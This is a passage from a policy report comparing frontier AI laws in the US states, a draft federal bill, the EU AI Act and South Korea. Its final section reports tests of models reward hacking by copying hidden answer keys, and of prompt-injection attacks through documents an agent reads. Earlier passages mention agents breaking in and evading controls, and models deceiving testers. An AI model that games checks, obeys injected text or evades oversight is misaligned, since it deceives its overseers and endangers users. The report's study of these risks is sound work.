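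The remaining option is to base the rules on the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. Dean Ball had earlier preferred relying on ordinary laws about conduct to writing new AI rules for each sector, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Their sample trigger for regulation would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

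Much of their case against compute thresholds rests on o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering and released in 2024. It did better the more computing power it used on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's failed SB 1047. Thresholds can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper and ordinary models cross them.

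Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers use models to write training data for other models, and the law would have to specify whether that work counts and how to treat training runs that fail and restart. States might answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered by one state's law but not another's.

A law that applies only to large models would miss dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a company's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage its security. A company might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the law's threshold.

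Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use are worse suited to frontier risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to tell, and they may be the people it deceives. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. The criticism about breadth is fair for the Texas bill, but less so for Colorado's new act, which is narrower.

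Supporters of separate rules compare a frontier developer with a bank. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its controls fail, and American law regulates much of finance by the kind and size of institution. Developers are similar because they keep running and changing their models. It makes sense to approve medicines one at a time, by contrast, because a medicine that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later.

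Suppose a developer improves a model without retraining it, by letting it reason for ten times as long, giving it better software tools and having fifty copies work together. The training compute has not changed, so a model that was below a compute threshold is still below it, however much the changes add to its capabilities. If the model was already above the threshold, lawyers can dispute whether the changed system counts as a new model.

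Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule, the company is covered throughout because of its spending. They suggest that it report new abilities at regular intervals, as well as any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability, whatever it calls the result. This handles the example well, but someone must still judge what counts as "substantial". And because coverage depends on the developer's spending, a start-up that spends $20 million building better tools around somebody else's open-weight model could produce the same system and have no duties under the rule.

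Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a broader version of this objection. They say that if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, their approach would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. They recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, which is close to Kapoor and colleagues' position on resilience.

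### California, New York and Illinois

California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the state amended in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois became the third state to pass such a law in July 2026, with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

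All three combine a model-based trigger with an entity-based one. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this combination as a sensible intermediate step. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* confirms that California and New York use the same two figures.

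Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
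| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, describes the difference in deadlines, and a guide by the software reseller Carahsoft gives the Illinois penalties. New York's penalties were originally going to be ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company that only just counts as large, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may well worry it more.

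The laws require a large developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then to do what it has described, but they do not set a level of safety. This makes a vague framework easier to obey than an ambitious one, which is a weakness given that Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework a score of 18%. The Illinois auditor will check whether a company has met the act's requirements, including keeping its own promises, but does not have to decide whether those promises are good enough.

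"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

New York and Illinois define critical incidents narrowly. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. There was no sign that the break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 hurt anyone, so OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report unless the agents had also deceived it to get around its controls. An early warning system should collect near misses like this one.

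The New York act places no duties on deployers and, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes, does not regulate them as a separate class. The hospital could read the developer's report to see which languages the model supports and which uses the developer restricts, but the developer does not have to report how often the model drops details from a long document. The act leaves all other legal duties in place, so the hospital must still follow medical and privacy law.

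### A national law in two drafts

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a much broader federal law, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes its provisions on frontier developers, which cover published frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and audits by private organisations licensed by CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. The heavier duties would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In the same article, Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calls federal pre-emption (a national law's power to displace state laws on the same matter) a "non-starter".

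Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the single revenue threshold with three tiers, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
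| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; register; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its protections are adequate |

The bill improves on the state laws in some ways. Any theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical incident, and so does any loss of control of the model, even if nobody is injured. A "substantial modification" can include adding a new feature, so a developer that improves its model without retraining it might have to publish a new report. But because the upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. This is odd, because Anderljung and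 colleagues worried about models that developers use internally and never release.

The licensed verifiers are the most original part. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license private organisations that showed they were independent of the AI industry and had a sound plan for testing. Each very large developer would hire one and give it access to its staff, systems and records. At least every six months, the verifier would send the same report to the developer and the government, listing any weaknesses and how to correct them. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough.

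The bill does not require the developer to follow the recommendations, although later regulations might. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days and later for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports this arrangement. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he argues that licensing verifiers is better than writing detailed technical standards into law, because AI abilities and good practice keep changing. His argument is persuasive. A verifier would at least assess whether a framework is good enough, which an Illinois auditor need not do.

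The verifier's independence is less certain. The developer chooses the verifier, and a verifier with few possible customers has a reason to please them. But it could lose its licence if models it had checked had inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. Losing the licence is the main risk it faces, because it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The standard it applies is also loose, because protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects to cure several diseases could use that to justify a lot of risk.

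The pre-emption clause separates how companies build AI from how people use it. States could no longer set their own rules requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, audit them or report incidents. They could still regulate deployers and users, protect children, set rules for their own agencies and enforce general laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Most of Colorado's act should remain in force because its duties on developers concern decisions about people, not catastrophes.

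Obernolte and Trahan want to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The state rules for frontier developers are fairly consistent so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely follows the other two in its definitions and thresholds. States would keep some influence under the bill, because their attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports and could sue developers. However, the pre-emption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so state duties could end months before the federal ones began.

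LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. As of September, the last action it listed was the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. If the bill has not passed by the time the Congress elected in November takes office on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### A bank that trains its own version

The line between building and using AI is hard to apply to a company that does both. Suppose a large bank downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The bank fine-tunes the model on old loan files to draft credit assessments, which adds 10²⁰ operations, or one two-millionth of the original amount.

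The FRONTIER Act and the state laws count the original training and any later fine-tuning together. This could mean that the bank's version is a frontier model and the bank is a frontier developer. It could also mean that the total is for a company that keeps building on its own earlier model, and that the bank is responsible only for the operations it added. New York's definition supports the second reading, because it is based on how much computing power the person used. The second reading also makes more sense, because the first would turn thousands of ordinary companies into frontier developers. But none of the texts clearly rules out the first.

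If a court chose the first reading, the state laws would treat the bank as a *large* frontier developer, because they count all of its revenue, including mortgage interest. The bank would have to publish a framework explaining how it prevents its credit model from helping someone make chemical weapons. The federal bill avoids this for most banks by also requiring $1 billion of spending on AI development.

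The bill uses a wider definition of developer for pre-emption, one that includes anyone who trains a model for internal use, so the bank probably fits it. Pre-emption still would not free the bank from Colorado's duty to explain a refused loan, because a refused loan has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

A state rule that made banks test fine-tuned credit models for racial bias would be less secure against pre-emption. The bill expressly protects state rules on use only if they put no duties on developers about training or evaluating models, and this rule would impose such a duty. It should still survive, because the pre-emption clause covers only catastrophic risk, which does not include lending bias, though a bank's lawyers could argue otherwise.

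Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. That hardly matters while only the bank's credit department uses the model, but it would matter if the bank published its version. On the more sensible reading, nobody would then have to report that version to the government. An emergency order against the original model would also cover fine-tuned copies, but it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them. It might therefore not bind a bank that had downloaded the weights months earlier.

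### Large firms and ordinary harm

Perault's worry about start-ups also applies to frontier rules, and Anderljung and colleagues partly share it. They warn that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and that regulators who depend on the industry for expertise may come to favour it. Several of the authors worked for companies that might benefit, so the warning is to their credit, but their employment is also a reason to examine their proposals carefully.

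The usual reply, which is convincing on direct costs, is that these laws put most of the cost on the largest companies. A start-up that has not trained a model with 10²⁶ operations has no duties under them, and one that has, but earns little, must only publish short reports and disclose critical incidents. The three states penalise developers for failing to publish, report or keep promises. None of them requires a licence or copies the liability for harm that Ng attacked in SB 1047.

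Large firms can still gain in less obvious ways. The state laws require developers to explain how they use the industry's agreed best practices, which the largest developers heavily influence. A start-up that later grows into the upper tiers would have to adopt practices its rivals designed.

The other main objection is that frontier rules do not cover most of the harm AI does. Toner and Fist point out that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems. Suppose the model in the notes tool leaves penicillin allergies out of patients' notes at hundreds of hospitals, and more than 50 patients die over a year. None of these laws would count this as a catastrophe, because the deaths did not come from a single incident and the model did none of the things on the list.

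Supporters answer that frontier rules are one part of a larger set. Anderljung and colleagues say that governments should also deal urgently with the harms of current systems, and a state can pass a frontier law and a use-based law in the same year. Both laws together might still not help the hospital. A frontier law requires the developer to check its model for risks involving weapons and loss of control, and a use-based law requires the hospital to check its own tool. Neither requires the developer to tell the hospital that the model omits details from long documents, or to fix the problem, although EU law gives developers some duties towards companies that build on their models.

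## The case for duties on every party in the chain

Some people would put legal duties on the developer, the application company and the deployer. Each can prevent mistakes in the hospital's notes tool that the other two cannot. If the law leaves one out, patients have to rely on that organisation's goodwill, or on whatever its customers managed to put in a contract.

Drug safety already works roughly this way. The manufacturer tests a drug and lists its side effects, and the doctor needs that list to decide whether the drug suits the patient. Reports of bad reactions go back to the manufacturer and the regulator, so the manufacturer learns sooner of reactions too rare to appear in its trials. Supporters of linked duties want something similar for AI. Developers would pass information about known weaknesses down the chain, deployers would report mistakes back up it, and a rule would settle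 who is responsible once somebody changes the product.

These duties could sit in one law or in several that fit together. The American laws do not yet fit together, since none of them makes the model's developer warn the hospital about omissions. The comparison with medicines is limited, however, because a regulator approves a drug for named conditions, while a general-purpose model has no such list, so its developer can't describe how well it does every job.

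Spreading duties around can also weaken them, because each company may assume another has done the checking. The usual answer is to give each party a different task. The EU did this in its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or any sexual images of children. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that amended the EU AI Act, introduced the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not sell a system meant for making such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. Someone who retouches holiday photographs with a poorly safeguarded tool has not broken the ban, but the company that sold it may have.

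### Reliability and catastrophe as one subject

An engineering argument also supports treating the work of developers and deployers as connected. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. They object to describing it as mainly an effort to prevent human extinction because, they say, this can put off researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and make people who reject the predictions of extinction resist ordinary safety measures too.

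To support this, they searched two large databases in November 2023 for papers that combined AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They found 2,666, added 117 by following citations from influential papers, and kept 383 after screening. They sorted these into eight groups by the risk each paper addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the next largest with the difficulty of monitoring what a system is doing. The smallest covered "undesirable behavior", such as AI systems tampering with their own goals or resisting correction, and included the papers on existential risk.

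Some methods clearly serve both ends of the chain. Techniques for looking inside a model might help explain why it drops an allergy from a long note and help testers find out whether it is deceiving them. Training a model to cope with unusual input could make it better at reading badly formatted notes and harder to jailbreak. The overlap is only partial, because jailbreaks are designed to defeat the model and messy notes are not. A model that handles 99.9% of notes correctly can still fail every time on a prompt that an attacker has spent a week looking for.

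The review shows that a large body of research on everyday reliability is called AI safety, but it is weaker evidence about the field's priorities. A search for "robust" was bound to turn up many papers on robustness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most work published without peer review, including company research and online forums, where much of the discussion of extreme risks takes place. Their search also ended just as the first companies were publishing frontier safety frameworks.

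People who work on catastrophic risks have a reason to be wary of a merger. An agency with one budget for all AI risks might receive a thousand complaints a year about refused loans and none about engineered pandemics. If it based its spending on complaints, it would spend almost nothing on the harms that could kill the most people. Similarly, a funder who divided money in proportion to the papers in the review would give the least to research on AI systems that resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they do not mean to diminish existential risks. Their argument is good support for sharing methods and staff, but much weaker support for a single list of priorities. A law can cover the whole chain and still provide separate duties and specialists for catastrophic risk.

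### What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is the fullest attempt to put duties on the whole chain. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Apart from these bans, the Act's main duties fall on developers, the makers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use those systems.

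Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties, even if nobody uses the model for anything sensitive. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can produce language or turn text into images or video. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and keep that information up to date. Developers of free, open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk.

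The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it matches the most advanced ones. These exceptions partly answer the objection that computing power is a poor proxy for danger.

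A developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission counts loss of control over a model among the risks, alongside risks to safety and fundamental rights. The duty to reduce risk goes further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require large developers to keep their own promises. A company can show that it complies with the EU rules by following a code of practice, or in another way that the Commission finds adequate.

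The makers of high-risk systems have the longest list of duties. An application company that sells recruitment software, for example, must manage the product's risks throughout its life, use suitable data to train and test it, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The product must keep automatic logs and be appropriately accurate and secure. Before selling it, the company must assess whether it meets the requirements and sign a declaration that it does. Some products also need approval from an outside body. The law blog Data Protection Report compares these duties to product safety law, which many makers of financial and recruitment software have never had to deal with. It describes the duties of deployers as more familiar, because they resemble existing data protection and employment law.

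The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out those duties in full. A deployer must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to trained people with real authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and anyone using a system from the Act's list of sensitive uses to help make decisions about people must tell those people.

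Article 26 also requires deployers to report problems back up the chain. A deployer that has reason to think a system is dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and tell the maker or distributor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the maker. Makers of high-risk systems have to keep monitoring their products after sale, so the reports should reach somebody with a duty to act on them.

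### When a customer becomes a maker

Companies often change the AI they buy, and Article 25 sets out when this changes their duties. An organisation is treated as the maker of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original maker is then no longer responsible for that version.

The original maker still has to help the new one. Since the Omnibus, it must provide enough technical documentation for the new maker to check compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original maker clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. That exception is fair to a company whose customer ignores its warnings, but it also gives every supplier of general office software a reason to avoid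 these duties by adding one sentence to its documents.

The maker of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or components, setting out the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this will work for a start-up that downloads a model's weights without ever speaking to the developer. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), breaking these rules can now cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover.

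Fine-tuning has a separate test. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the developer of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that can't find the original figure can use a third of the Act's thresholds instead. A company that exceeds the limit normally has to document only its own changes and data. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that a company that modifies a systemic-risk model to this extent takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

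The bank that adds 10²⁰ operations to an open-weight model of 2 × 10²⁶ can therefore tell much more easily in Europe than in America whether it counts as a model developer. It would have to do about 670,000 times as much training before the Commission treated it as one. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the bank can plan around them. The bank still has the duties of a high-risk system's maker under the Act if it builds its own system to assess people's creditworthiness, which is a listed high-risk use. That seems right, because the bank is responsible for the part it built and not for whether the model could help design a weapon.

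The high threshold leaves a gap in documentation. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks, yet if the change falls below the threshold, it may be nobody's job to update the model's documentation. The guidelines seem to leave that to the original developer, who did not make the change and may not know about it. The maker of a high-risk system has to document the finished system anyway, but for other systems the only description of the model may predate the fine-tuning.

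### The notes tool, and a version that ranks patients

As long as the notes tool only summarises, it is probably not high-risk, because medical summaries are not among the listed sensitive uses. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude even software that transcribes emergency calls. The tool could still be high-risk as a medical device. Software for storing or searching records usually isn't a medical device, but software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment can be, so a lot depends on what the application company says the tool is for.

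If the tool is neither, the Act adds little. The developer must give the application company information about the model's limits. The application company may have to mark the summaries as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Both the application company and the hospital must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus makes clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level. The Act doesn't require the application company to test for missing allergies, or the hospital to report them. Medical and privacy law still apply, and new EU product liability rules will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026.

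This gives little protection when a busy doctor may read the tool's output instead of the notes. The Act classifies tools mainly by their makers' stated purpose, and much less by how staff use them.

The application company might then add a function that ranks patients in the emergency department by urgency. Emergency triage is a listed use, and the draft guidelines give almost exactly this example of a high-risk system, even where the software makes no clinical assessment. Because the ranking function is one module of a larger product, the whole product may become high-risk, including the summariser. Having a doctor make the final decision does not change that. The Act exempts software that only does preparatory work, but the draft guidelines interpret this exception narrowly. As Mondaq explains, pointing someone to relevant information can count as preparation, while a specific recommendation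 plays a "decisive role". On this reading, the exception would not cover a ranking, though it might cover a summary.

Whether the list covers software that ranks patients for planned operations is less clear. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the list also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. In one of the European Commission's draft examples, software that finds people who need preventive care stays outside the list as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. Software that moves patients up or down a public waiting list would therefore probably be on the list. If either kind of ranking tool also gives clinical guidance about individual patients, it may be a medical device as well, and both sets of requirements would apply.

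Once these rules apply, the application company will have to test the ranking on suitable patient data, document it and assess its compliance before selling it. The hospital will need a trained person who can overrule the ranking, and will have to tell patients about it. A public hospital must also register its use and assess its effects on fundamental rights. If the tool puts a patient with sepsis near the bottom of the list and the patient dies before anyone notices, the hospital must tell the application company immediately, and then the authorities. If the cause lies in the model, the application company can use its written agreement to get help from the developer, so the developer would learn of the failure too.

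The outcome is different if the hospital makes the change itself. Suppose the original tool has a box for extra requests, and the emergency department starts using it to sort waiting patients. The hospital has given the tool a new, high-risk purpose, so it probably becomes the maker under Article 25. It would need risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment for a product it didn't build. If the application company had ruled out high-risk uses, it would not have to provide the documents. The hospital could demand a written agreement, but a supplier that had forbidden the use would have little reason to sign one.

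Hardly any hospital could meet those duties, so the sensible course would be to stop and buy a product designed for triage. The rule works well if managers know about it, but an emergency department could trigger it on a busy Saturday without anyone having decided to build a medical product.

### A law running at two speeds

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products, but did not change the duties of model developers.

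| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; measures to improve staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers, with two more years for models already on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model developers; most duties to disclose AI use and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and of children |
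| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices |

A triage tool that is also a medical device will have to meet one set of duties eight months before the other. A high-risk system that is on the market before its duties take effect comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the maker can go on selling new copies of the unchanged design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

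This exemption makes sense for lifts, which stay the same for years, but is harder to apply to a product whose underlying model may change every few months. If the application company moves the ranking tool to a newer model in 2029, that may or may not count as a significant design change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses how often AI systems change and reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain.

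The EU's official reasons for the delay, given in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), are that the technical standards that would tell makers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those makers. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, puts more of the blame on the national governments. Standards are voluntary and a company can prove compliance without them, but the law cannot work without someone to enforce it. Data Protection Report found that most member states would not have their authorities in place by the August 2026 deadline.

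The Act's rules for AI models were easier to put into practice. They cover far fewer companies, which are supervised by a central EU body and had a code of practice to follow. The rules for high-risk systems need authorities in 27 countries and standards that suit both exam-marking software and surgical robots. Europe's experience therefore supports one argument for separate frontier rules, which is that duties on a few developers can be put into practice faster than duties on everybody. But rules that take effect sooner don't necessarily prevent more harm. AI systems make decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients every day, and for now these people have few of the protections the Act promised them.

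Developers must already send information to the companies that build on their models, partly so that those companies can meet their own obligations. Because of the delay, most of those obligations will not take effect until the end of 2027. Before that date, a company that does not read the documents breaks no high-risk rule, and a deployer does not have to report a dangerous system back up the chain. Until then, a hospital that deploys AI has much the same protection as it would under a frontier law alone. Two laws that took effect on the same day would have protected it better than one statute with staggered dates.

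### Small organisations and unfinished standards

The Omnibus lightens some duties for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized makers, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management system to their size. If they break the rules, the lower of two maximum fines applies. They also get priority in a new EU scheme for testing products under supervision. The EU softened the staff training duty for everyone, after finding that it especially burdened smaller businesses.

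Most of this relief goes to makers, while Article 26 has no exemption for small deployers. If the garden centre with twelve staff were in Dublin instead of Denver, it could still use software to score job applicants after December 2027, but it would need to train somebody to oversee the software, keep the logs, watch for problems and tell applicants that the software is being used. None of these tasks is very expensive if the software company supplies clear instructions and the right settings, but otherwise the owner has to work out the law alone.

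Some critics think the EU should have changed more. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Omnibus provided more time but left most of the Act's design faults in place. The standards are meant to work across very different sectors, so a standard that suits one may be nearly meaningless in another. Too few outside bodies are qualified to assess products that fall under several laws. Raposo thinks this uncertainty favours companies that can afford lawyers, and warns that a start-up that doesn't know which assessments it needs may still not know in 2027. The Good Lobby (2026) suggests that the Omnibus may have made the rules more complicated.

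Raposo is convincing on standards and assessment bodies, because postponing a deadline creates neither. The objection that only a few frontier developers can confidently tell whether a model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold is weaker, because they are also nearly the only companies that need to know. Raposo's overall verdict is also a little harsh. Requiring makers to disclose known failure modes to whoever takes over their role, with fines for refusing, changes the Act's design and strengthens the part that links one company's duties to another's.

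AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, makes the opposite complaint in *The AI Omnibus*. It says the EU should never have reopened the Act, and should have worked on guidance, standards and enforcement instead of weakening safeguards before they applied. AlgorithmWatch and Raposo both wanted the standards finished. They disagree about whether the requirements themselves were too heavy, and neither has much evidence, because nobody has had to comply with them yet.

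### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea has also put both levels into one law, and its duties on sensitive uses started first. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to accidents. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending must plan for its risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible.

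The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is tiny by European standards, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This leniency made it easier to start on time, but it gives large companies little financial reason to comply.

The South Korean act also leaves a gap at the end of the chain. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A hospital that buys a tool for its own doctors generally counts as a user, and the act has no equivalent of Article 26 for users. The organisation most likely to notice a dangerous ranking therefore has no duty under the act to report it.

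## How much of a deployed system's safety comes from the model

Any law on AI rests on an assumption about where safety comes from. If it comes mostly from the model, a hospital can do little beyond choosing a good one, and the law should concentrate on developers. Rules for developers will miss most of the problem if safety comes mostly from how people set the model up and use it. The three views disagree about this more than about any other matter of fact, and experiments can settle part of it. By the end of 2026, researchers had given many models the same test to see how much the model matters, and had put one model in several settings to see how much the setting matters.

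### What the customer inherits

Models differ widely in how often they cheat, or "reward hack", which means getting a passing result without doing the work, for example by copying a hidden answer key. In December 2026 the AI safety start-up Gray Swan published a comparison based on 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

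Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says models often learn to cheat in training. If training rewards a model for passing a check, the model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. Customers then receive a model that has already learned to cheat. Gray Swan thinks the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If a company's agent had ten such chances a day and behaved as it did in the tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every twelve days, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about six times a day.

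A deployed agent can also inherit a model's tendency to obey hostile instructions hidden in something it reads, such as a referral letter. When Gray Swan gave attackers 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports success rates of 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, both of which have downloadable weights.

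Even at 2.3%, a persistent attacker could still get through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, which is a simplification, someone with 300 attempts would get past Gemini 4 Argon more than a third of the time. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3% succeeded, counting only attacks in which the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* covers an earlier competition in which all 22 models failed at least once. One attack got an agent to open another patient's medical record.

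False statements are harder to compare, because a model that answers more questions correctly can also mislead users more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions in subjects that include health and law. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer when it should have declined or admitted ignorance. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, at 68%.

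A hypothetical comparison of two models, each asked 100 questions, shows why both numbers matter. The first model gets 50 right and answers a tenth of the rest wrongly, which makes 5 false statements. The second gets 70 right but answers half of the rest wrongly, which makes 15, so it misleads users three times as often despite giving more correct answers.

An organisation choosing a supplier should therefore look up the exact model rather than rely on the developer's name. Google's Gemini 4 models resisted hostile text best in Gray Swan's tests, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate that the press reported. The organisation also has to decide which failure would hurt it most, since no model led on everything. In an earlier round of its factual test, Artificial Analysis found that models from three laboratories led across six subjects, and recommended choosing a model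 for the particular use.

The choice of model matters even more to a company that downloads one and runs it on its own computers, because the company doesn't get the monitoring that a developer can put around its own service. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that such a company needs to know the model has "reasonable alignment built in".

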